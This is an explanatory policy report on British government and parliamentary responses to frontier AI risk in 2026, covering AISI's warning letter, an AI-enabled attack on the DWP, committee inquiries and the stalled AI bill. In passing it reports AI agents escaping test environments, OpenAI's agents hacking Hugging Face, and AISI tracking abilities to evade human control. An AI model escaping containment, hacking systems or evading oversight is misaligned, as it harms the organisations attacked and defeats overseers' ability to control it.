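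According to Narayan, existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He also wrote that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. If he meant the organisations that the agents broke into, the two claims are compatible, but they imply that an organisation could meet the standards and still depend for its safety on how well somebody else contained an agent.

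Most of the measures Narayan listed were for defence and recovery. The government had committed £115 million to two new programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build the capacity to respond to incidents caused by AI agents. Another £210 million was for the cyber security of public services, and £90 million over three years was for the wider economy. Narayan said ministers would consider strengthening the guidance on autonomous systems, but he announced no new legal duty on the companies that build them. AISI had halted the relevant work after its own incident, published an investigation and begun to tighten its test environments.

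Two days later the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about Anthropic's decision to withhold its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He said Narayan's presence in Cabinet had "lifted the level of the conversation" inside government.

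Later that month he went further at the United Nations, telling world leaders that they must heed warnings from people in the industry that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He said decisions about AI were "too important to be left to chance" and belonged to elected governments. Hughes reported that he planned to pursue the subject through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

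### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

British organisations reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks from September. Many involved software that connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), drawing on NCSC guidance, explained that the model plans a step, examines the result and adapts its next attempt. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked. On 3 November it forecast that AI-powered malicious software was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

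On Friday 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) announced that some of its online services were disrupted, and it later confirmed a cyberattack. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, dates the incident to the Thursday. The department took services offline as a precaution, and they were still down on 1 December. Regular payments continued, and claimants who missed appointments because of the attack would not lose money. Some of the affected systems held personal data, but the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken it.

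In a single answer to MPs on the Monday, Burnham first said that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" an attack using AI tools, and a little later said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office was more cautious than Burnham himself, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested it was enabled by AI tools". Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI.

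Downing Street's weaker wording fits the published evidence better than Burnham's "confirming", which came while the investigation was still under way. Speed alone proves little, since conventional hacking software is also fast, and nobody in government had said which features of the attack pointed to AI. Martin noted that ministers had named neither a suspect nor the agency behind the assessment. They also had not said whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself.

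### AISI's letter and the hearing of 30 November

Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday after the attack. The four-page letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, reached him on the Sunday, and the government published it the next afternoon.

The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain, that on the current course ...", "with potentially significant consequences for harm". They were more certain that existing safety methods "have significant limitations", and said there was no reliable evidence that these methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

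Much of their evidence concerned the use of AI to develop AI. According to a summary in Inc. Russia (2026), the directors cited Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of its research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did almost six working days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The directors thought development could speed up considerably in 2027.

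The directors thought the danger could arise even if AI did not take over the whole process. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company will have to use other AI systems to do the checking. Any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Outsiders might also learn of this late, because companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that the directors were also concerned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it had begun.

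The directors also included several reasons for doubt. Progress could slow for lack of computing power or new training data, or because models cannot interpret ambiguous results on their own. Many of the figures were the companies' internal estimates. The figures also measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the next model improves. Six days of agents' work may be worth much less than six days of a good researcher's, particularly if half of it is unusable.

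At the start of the hearing, his first before the Liaison Committee as Prime Minister, Burnham promised "something significant" about AI. When Liam Byrne asked how Britain would defend itself against AI-enabled attacks and the loss of control, Burnham read out passages from the letter, including "highly uncertain". He told the MPs the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to Byrne's transcript. He also said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

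The statement Burnham's office published was more confident than anything in the directors' conclusion. In it, he said that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves and that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". That was a defensible political judgement, since a government may need to prepare for a danger it thinks uncertain.

Amodei endorsed Burnham's message the same day. He agreed that humans must stay in control but said the principle "needs real mechanisms behind it" (AFP in Vanguard, 2026). That evening the government published the Prime Minister's two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

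### Why Burnham changed his mind

Politico interviewed ministers, officials and technology executives about Burnham's change of view on AI, and the Greek news site enikos.gr published a detailed account of its article. Allies said that AI had always been on his mind and that no single event had changed his view. Reports of rapid progress had accumulated, and many people had pressed the subject on him, including the Canadian and French leaders, his own ministers, British intelligence officials and King Charles.

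The anonymous accounts were less flattering. One official had the impression that Burnham did not care about AI at all when he arrived. Another source said the attack on the DWP convinced him that matters were now serious. By this account, he had already been briefed on growing threats to encryption, and after the attack he asked AISI to set out its strongest concerns in time for the hearing. Someone familiar with the preparations said Burnham and his team rushed to work out his four principles for an international agreement over the weekend. Some officials suspected he simply wanted a news story for a 90-minute appearance. A senior official rejected that and said Burnham did not make big interventions on subjects he had not thought about deeply.

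His public record partly supports each version. He had taken up the subject by his September speech at the United Nations, two months before the attack, so the attack cannot have been the whole cause. But the claim that AI was always on his mind is hard to reconcile with his admission about the Cabinet post. The attack explains the timing, since the calls to Amodei and Hassabis, the letter and the hearing all came within three days of the DWP's announcement.

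If Burnham did ask for AISI's strongest concerns, MPs should not treat the letter as an unprompted warning. But the directors' repeated hedging suggests that they did not exaggerate their concerns to satisfy the request.

### What the government did next

The AI Cabinet Committee that Burnham announced at the hearing is responsible for both the opportunities of AI and its safety, so ministers now have a place to settle the conflict between growth and caution. It may also reduce the fragmentation that Ball criticised in July.

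He ordered three inquiries into cyber security. The first was an urgent investigation into the cause of the attack, though Martin could not establish how it differed from the normal procedure after such an incident. The DWP would carry out an expert-led review to find lessons for the rest of government, and the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, would commission a rapid review of every department's defences. The government also promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

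The departments' weaknesses were already known. In its Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026, the government admitted that its approach over many years had failed. It also said it could not meet its target of protecting all public bodies from known weaknesses by 2030. Another review may show which departments have the worst weaknesses, but fixing them will take money and staff.

The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much will go towards understanding the models and how much towards protecting computers from hackers.

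In the days after the hearing, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disrupted their first, The Week reported. The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan for businesses and the public on 9 December, after delaying it repeatedly.

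## How Parliament examines AI risk

Burnham gave his warning to the Liaison Committee, which by convention questions the prime minister a few times a year. MPs and peers have other ways to make ministers explain what they are doing about AI, but none of these can force a minister to change a policy.

### What MPs and peers can demand

| Instrument | What it can produce | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
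| Select committee inquiry | Witnesses, documents and a government reply, normally within two months | Make ministers accept a recommendation |
| Question to a minister | An answer on the public record | Make the answer informative |
| Westminster Hall debate | A speech in reply from a minister | Hold a vote on the subject |
| Lords debate | A minister's reply to peers, many of them specialists | Bind the government |
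| All-party group | Meetings with experts, companies and campaigners | Summon anyone or require a reply |

Select committees have Parliament's strongest powers to examine AI risk. Commons rules let them send for people, papers and records, though nearly all witnesses come voluntarily. A committee can formally summon a private person who is in the United Kingdom, but the Commons has not fined anyone for defying a committee since 1666. Committees cannot summon people who are abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, declined several invitations from the Commons culture committee without penalty. The heads of most frontier AI companies also live abroad and could do the same.

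Witnesses to parliamentary committees get some legal protection, which matters to people who have left an AI company and signed agreements not to criticise it. British courts cannot hold a witness's evidence against them, but American courts do not have to follow that rule.

Committee chairs also write letters between hearings. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked Narayan about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient. She also asked how Matt Clifford could take a lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which invests public money in research, much of it related to AI. She requested a reply within two weeks and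 said she intended to publish it.

Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September and received a short reply within a week. Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but said he had written an article for The Times, a copy of which he enclosed. He added that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

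MPs can question each department in the Commons on a rota, and the Prime Minister on most Wednesdays. They can also send written questions. If the Speaker agrees that a matter is urgent, a minister must come to the Commons the same day. Ministers must answer truthfully but may answer vaguely, and they usually decline to discuss future legislation.

All-party parliamentary groups are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest. They have no official powers, and outside organisations often run them. The Big Innovation Centre provides the secretariat for the group on AI. The centre's *AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025) lists the people for one meeting, including staff from Santander and Airbus Protect, the BBC's technology editor and several peers. Such meetings help MPs, who have few staff, learn a technical subject, but the organisers can influence which speakers they hear.

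MPs can also get politically neutral briefings from the House of Commons Library. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), published in October, introduces the subject and notes that researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

### Doubts about catastrophe in 2024

Three months after the Bletchley summit, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee objected to the summit's emphasis on extreme risks. The committee had studied large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) reported that its members thought the government's view of AI safety was too narrow and wanted it to do more to help Britain benefit from the technology. They judged "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" to be exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals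 are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. They were more worried about cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material.

The peers also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain so much influence over their regulators that the rules end up serving the companies. The Society for Computers and Law reported that the peers considered this danger "real and growing". Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, had raised the related concern that private companies were defining what counted as the frontier. The committee had doubts about extinction, but it still did not trust the developers. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* notes that the committee also advocated mandatory safety tests.

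The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Greg Clark, reported in May 2024, after two years of debate about whether Britain needed a general AI law. It accepted the government's sector-by-sector approach and the five broad principles behind it, such as safety and fairness, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if that approach proved too weak. In its announcement, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee described this as the last report of the 2019–24 Parliament and addressed it to whoever won the election. The ministers whose policy it had examined were about to lose office, and the committee would no longer exist to follow up its advice.

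### The debates of December 2025 and January 2026

Iqbal Mohamed, the MP for Dewsbury and Batley, secured a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber. Extracts in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) show that Narayan, who had been a minister for three months, answered points from about a dozen MPs.

Many of their concerns were about products people already used. Mohamed, Danny Chambers, Jim Shannon and Luke Charters raised health advice from chatbots. Emily Darlington spoke about technical standards, and Victoria Collins spoke about trust. Martin Wrigley wanted regulators to distinguish the technology from its uses, and the Conservative Ben Spencer asked about growth. Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, pressed the government on its plans for a general AI law.

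Another MP had worked for Ofcom, the communications regulator, when Britain chose not to regulate the internet in order to encourage innovation. According to Westminster Brief, the MP argued that large companies had taken over much of the internet anyway. The MP also said that officials could audit services provided by people but had no equivalent for AI tools. Sarah Russell, a former equality lawyer, challenged Narayan's claim that existing law prevents discrimination by AI. She knew of no British case on the kind of algorithmic bias she had described.

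Narayan offered to look at any gap in equality law that she could identify, and at how chatbots could prioritise NHS advice. He promised to keep Parliament informed about the timing of any consultation before a bill, but would not say whether there would be one. He told MPs that regulators should deal with "the vast majority of AI" at the point of use, which leaves open what should happen to the rest, most likely the most capable models.

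Seven weeks later the Lords debated superintelligent AI, meaning systems that would far exceed human abilities in almost every field. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the debate and asked whether Ofcom had the expertise and resources for its work on AI. Lord Tarassenko discussed definitions, and Baroness Foster and Baroness Neville-Jones spoke about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Other peers suggested further regulation.

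Baroness Lloyd replied for the government. In the extracts in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she accepted that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. She confirmed that AISI was tracking abilities that could help a system evade human control, and mentioned a £15 million research programme on keeping AI aligned with human values. She said the government was prepared to take further action, but like Narayan she would not speculate about legislation. She finished by discussing AI growth zones, investment and skills, and argued that Britain would be safest if it led in developing and using AI.

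The two ministers between them conceded that controlling AI was a real problem and that more action might be needed, but they made no firm commitments. Neither debate could end in a vote showing how many members wanted a law.

### The human rights committee

On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, questioned three of the regulators that ministers were relying on: Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. At least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none had AI as its main job.

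The regulators said that the law on discrimination was largely adequate but that they lacked the money to enforce it. The equality commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said was equivalent to a 35% cut. The regulators wanted better coordination rather than a single AI regulator, arguing that AI has so many uses that a specialist in each sector would understand it better. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which are also valuable, dangerous and made by a large industry, and said that every developed country has a medicines regulator.

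Each side had a good point about a different problem. A sector regulator is well placed to judge whether an AI system treats loan applicants unfairly. But none of the three regulators could approve or refuse a new AI product, so a dangerous model could reach the public before any of them had examined it.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights sided with Chakrabarti. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), mostly concerns harms that AI is already doing, including sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and disciplinary action against workers. The committee found that developers could pass legal responsibility to the organisations using their systems, which often know less and have less power to prevent harm. It wanted duties for everyone in the supply chain, with heavier ones for riskier systems, and an independent body that could impose penalties. ITPro's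 *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that the committee also wanted to make some uses illegal, such as subliminal techniques that influence people without their knowledge.

In its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee pointed out that no regulator can test an AI system before release or block one that poses unacceptable risks. This gap, which the committee found through its concern with rights, also matters for catastrophic risk.

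Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, has gone further than the committee by introducing a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI. He accused the government of lacking urgency and said it would notice the growing risks too late if it waited to see what happened, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November.

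### "Guardrails for growth"

Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, questioned Narayan and two other ministers on 8 July for *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). It became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee after Burnham reorganised the departments. On 13 October it held the first hearing of a new, long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance.

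Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic appeared first that day and explained why safety concerns had led them to leave. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials came last, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But the MPs learned that each company used its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether a model had met it, as SCL reported. Outsiders can put little trust in that promise if they cannot see what the company counts as unsafe. The former employees could not establish what the companies were doing by October because they had already left,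 and some may have had grievances. MPs cannot easily tell which side is right, which is an argument for an independent check.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons paper HC 689), four weeks after the hearing and published it on 18 November 2026. That is fast for a select committee, though this one could also use evidence from the earlier inquiry. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, so ministers could not easily dismiss the report as an attack by the opposition.

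The committee presented safety as a condition for growth. Using estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, it calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure assumes that AI adds 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the top of the estimated range. The bottom of the range, 0.4 points, would give about £120 billion on the same assumptions. The committee argued that Britain will gain either sum only if people trust AI enough to use it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

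It also concluded that frontier AI was advancing faster than the country's ability to manage the risks. This differs greatly from the Lords committee's view in February 2024, although different people reached the two conclusions and AI systems had become far more capable in between.

### The ten gaps

The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework:

1. Ministers have not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
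2. No law guarantees public testers access to a model.
3. Nobody independent has to verify a developer's safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on how companies train and contain models, and on how they use them internally before release.
5. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before they release a high-risk system.
6. They do not have to report incidents or near misses.
7. No authority has adequate powers to restrict or halt an unsafe model.
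8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a company publishes a model's weights.
9. Responsibility for harm is unclear, and people who suffer it lack adequate ways to get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Recent events illustrate several of these gaps. The summer's escapes began in test and development environments, where a law on the sale of finished products would not have applied (gap 4). Anthropic could legally launch Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI (gap 2). The first gap may be the hardest to close, because the others depend on it. A regulator cannot decide whether to halt a model, and a court cannot decide whether its developer was negligent, until somebody has said how much risk is acceptable.

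The committee's proposals would apply mainly to systems that the government designates as high-risk. Developers of these systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Any important change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to introduce these duties, along with incident reporting and protected channels for whistleblowers.

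It thought five approaches might be necessary together:

- specific laws against known risks;
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a set of digital rights;
- criminal penalties for misusing AI to do harm;
- an international convention.

Each of these approaches has limits. Specific laws cover only foreseen dangers, while a general duty covers new ones but leaves companies unsure what they must do. Rights to redress help people only after they have been harmed. Criminal law can deter fraudsters, but an AI system may slip out of control without anyone intending a crime. An international convention could cover developers everywhere, but only if their governments sign it.

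### Why the regulator would be separate from AISI

The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Companies and the public would then know who had set a limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it. If AISI did all three jobs, unelected scientists would decide how much danger the country should tolerate.

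Separation could also protect AISI's relations with the companies, which might be less open with a body that could use its findings to block a launch. The committee says that AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that the country must protect both.

One drawback is that the regulator would need people who understand frontier models well enough to question a developer's evidence, and AISI and the companies already compete for them. If the regulator relied on AISI's experts instead, the companies might not see much difference between it and AISI. The legal power to demand access would also make voluntary cooperation less important, which weakens the case for keeping AISI separate from the regulator. The accountability argument is stronger because it would still apply if every company cooperated fully.

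The human rights committee also wants a new regulator, but a broader one that would oversee AI throughout the economy, including employers and public authorities that use it. Byrne's committee is mainly concerned with developers of high-risk systems. One organisation could perhaps do both jobs, though ministers would first have to decide how much of the existing regulators' work it should take over.

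### Could Britain stop a foreign model?

The new regulator would have the power to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee admits that most developers of advanced models are outside British jurisdiction.

The power would work best against a closed model that a company sells to British customers. The company can cut off access, and it has contracts and often staff in Britain that it would not want to lose. But Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 suggests that a company that could not quickly identify its British users would have to choose between shutting a model down worldwide and disobeying a British order. The British market is small enough that it might disobey. Suspension would also hurt any British business or hospital that depended on the model, so a regulator would hesitate to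 order it on uncertain evidence.

A regulator would have to use the power before an open-weight model was released. Afterwards, it could stop a British company from offering the model as a service, but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models.

A British order to pause training would affect work done in Britain, notably at London-based Google DeepMind, but would have little effect on a laboratory in California. If the regulator used the power often, companies might train their models abroad, where Britain would have even less control over them.

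*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the government's October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers could find it hard to enforce this power against a company with no assets in Britain.

The government had earlier rejected an emergency "kill switch". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that one could work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. This view is too pessimistic about closed models, because Britain needs no treaty to suspend a service to British users. But it is right about loss of control inside an American company, because the danger could spread to Britain even if the model were not sold there. The committee wants a convention as well, but says that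 negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

### What the committees have changed

The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its response to *Guardrails for growth* is due by 18 January 2027. The committee separately gave ministers three months to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency. When Byrne questioned Burnham on 30 November, neither mentioned a formal reply.

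Burnham did, however, propose principles that included rapid incident reporting and independent checks on developers, which correspond to two of the ten gaps. Byrne told him the principles echoed the committee's report, but Burnham credited conversations with the AI companies, AISI and other leaders. The committee may have helped make the ideas familiar, but a similar list could have come from any of those sources. His principles left out the regulator, and he did not say who would have the legal power to stop a model.

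The committees' clearest achievement is putting information on the public record. Former employees and their old companies answered the same MPs on the same day, and AISI, which had been slow to arrange a meeting with Byrne's committee, gave evidence in public. Regulators admitted they could not block a new AI product. Campaigners, journalists and peers amending a bill can use that evidence without waiting for ministers to accept a recommendation.

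Parliament's advice has had less effect when it requires a minister to confront the companies. The science committee had wanted the government to name uncooperative developers, but when Anthropic left AISI out in September 2026, the public learned of it from the press. In February 2024 the Lords committee wanted mandatory safety tests, which would have needed legislation. In early December 2026, British law still did not require developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

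## Why the promised AI bill has not come, and what was legislated instead

In one sentence of its manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for frontier AI developers and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament passed the ban within a year of the election, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. By early December 2026 ministers had still not introduced a bill on frontier developers, but they had added a clause on AI agents to a cyber security bill that was already well advanced.

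### How the bill slipped

The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 already made a weaker commitment than the manifesto. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but none of the roughly 40 bills it named for the session was an AI bill.

That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, made a firmer commitment, telling a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year. He said the legislation would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI a body at arm's length from ministers. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that a short bill that had been due before Christmas would not appear before the summer. By June Kyle was planning a comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright and would not be ready before the next King's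 Speech.

That speech, in May 2026, did not produce an AI bill either. But on 14 May the government brought back the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was unfinished from the previous session, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Two months later Burnham replaced Starmer.

Under Burnham, the government's message on AI legislation varied with the occasion. In early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). At Labour's party conference a few weeks later, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", but on 12 October he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for a comprehensive AI law, and the government's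 reply on 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators.

The current position dates from 30 November, when Burnham was asked about an AI bill and indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes the G20 will agree these principles in November 2027 as the Manchester Compact. He accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, but set no timetable for a British law.

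Waiting for the G20 could push an AI Act past the next general election. The cyber bill is a rough guide to the usual pace. The government announced it in July 2024 and introduced it 16 months later, and it was still in Parliament 28 months after the announcement. An AI bill announced in November 2027 and moving at the same pace would still be unfinished in March 2030, seven months after the last possible polling day. Ministers could go much faster if they drafted the bill during the negotiations, and Parliament has passed emergency laws in days.

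### Reasons given and reasons guessed

Kyle said he delayed the AI bill because he wanted a broader one, which fits what was happening in Parliament at the time. In the spring of 2025, peers led by Baroness Kidron kept amending his data bill to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they had trained on. Ministers got the data bill through partly by promising further work on copyright. But adding copyright to the AI bill tied a fairly narrow set of safety duties to one of the most bitter disputes in technology policy, when a short bill on testing could have gone first.

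Narayan's conference remarks were closer to an argument that Britain needs no such bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that the country has in effect already banned superintelligence. He said Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from the state forbidding the training.

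The argument also does not apply to most of the companies Labour had in mind, because they train their models abroad. In the closest British test case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but had to drop its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in Britain. Copyright law may discourage companies from training models in Britain, but it does not regulate the safety of a model trained in California and used in a British hospital.

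Burnham's case for an international agreement is stronger. Common rules would make it harder for a company to escape regulation by moving, and they would spare developers a different set of duties in every country. But the European Union has legislated without waiting for such an agreement. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* describes how Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks continuously, protect the model and report serious incidents promptly. If Britain copied those duties, companies that sell in both markets would have little extra to do.

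The other explanations rest on weaker evidence. The Guardian's sources said in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration that month, which is consistent with the sources' account. But ministers never gave this explanation themselves, and said at the time that they still intended to legislate. Starmer's preference for growth is well documented, but it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that the AI bill lost its place because of it.

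A government that finds time for 40 bills can find time for a short one on AI, so the lack of parliamentary time mostly reflects ministers' preference for other bills.

The reasons for the delay have changed as it has continued, which may suggest that neither government wanted the bill very much. Or successive ministers may have disagreed about what the bill was for.

### Lord Holmes's bill

One AI bill passed the House of Lords. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 as a private member's bill, meaning no minister sponsored it. The Lords passed it in May 2024, and it lapsed that month when Sunak called the election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. Without government support, it did not become law before the session ended in 2026.

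His bill would have created an AI Authority to look for gaps between existing regulators and make them work consistently. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have needed a responsible AI officer. Anyone training a model would have had to give the authority a record of the data and intellectual property they used.

This proposal was much wider than Labour's, which concerned a handful of developers. It would also have covered, for example, a recruitment agency that screens applicants with AI. But it was less demanding of those developers because it did not centre on testing frontier models before release, so Labour would still have needed a different bill to keep its manifesto promise.

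### Laws about chatbots

Parliament has legislated on AI products that the public already uses. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* reports that in March 2026 peers voted by 203 to 148 for Kidron's amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which would make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes or gives advice on terrorism. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that the amendment would criminalise people who had no intent or knowledge and would apply only to companies based in Britain.

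The government preferred to give ministers the power to amend the Online Safety Act 2023 by regulation, to reduce the harm from illegal AI-generated content. Hanson said the drafting was deliberately broad because there is no stable distinction between kinds of chatbot. Ministers would consult, and both Houses would have to approve the regulations. Kidron said the government's amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection".

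Both had a point. A detailed definition of a chatbot written in 2026 might be useless by 2028. But a power that ministers need not use protects nobody until they use it, and Parliament can only accept or reject the resulting regulations, not amend them. The same trade-off came up again in the autumn with the cyber bill.

### The cyber bill as it began

Since 2018 the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations have required organisations that run essential services to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The regulations cover energy, transport, water and health, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says a 2022 review found them vital but in need of updating.

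The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) date the bill's introduction to 12 November 2025. It extended the rules to four more kinds of organisation, as Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) sets out:

- medium and large data centres;
- companies that manage other organisations' IT;
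- companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances;
- suppliers that a regulator designates as critical to an essential service.

Westminster Brief reports that the minister told the Lords in July 2026 that companies that manage IT for customers have deep access to those customers' systems, which makes them an attractive way in for attackers. All these organisations would have to send a short notice to their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a report to the regulator within 72 hours. According to the UK government's *Incident reporting*, data centres and digital suppliers may also have to warn affected customers, which no current rule requires. Fines for serious breaches would depend on turnover.

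The data centre rules would apply to anyone who provides the service in Britain, wherever the company is established. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, they would start at one megawatt of computing load, or ten if a company runs the centre only for itself, and Ofcom would enforce them. Ministers could also order regulators, and the organisations they supervise, to take specific measures against a threat to national security, such as disconnecting a high-risk network from an operator's other systems.

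None of this concerned how AI companies build or contain their models. The Conservatives made the first attempt to change that on 5 February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Their spokesman Ben Spencer proposed an amendment on incident reporting, which TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) reproduces. It would have added, as a factor to consider, whether an incident involved a kind of failure not seen before in a machine-learning system, including near misses where somebody had prevented the damage.

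### What MPs and peers tried to add

Alex Sobel, the human rights committee's chair, proposed "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the Commons. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that he also wanted reports on the causes of AI emergencies, including systems that could escape human oversight. The bill left the Commons on 16 June without these powers.

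Peers examined it in detail on 1 and 3 September, after the summer's incidents had made the idea look less far-fetched. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or somebody turned it into a weapon. The government answered that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

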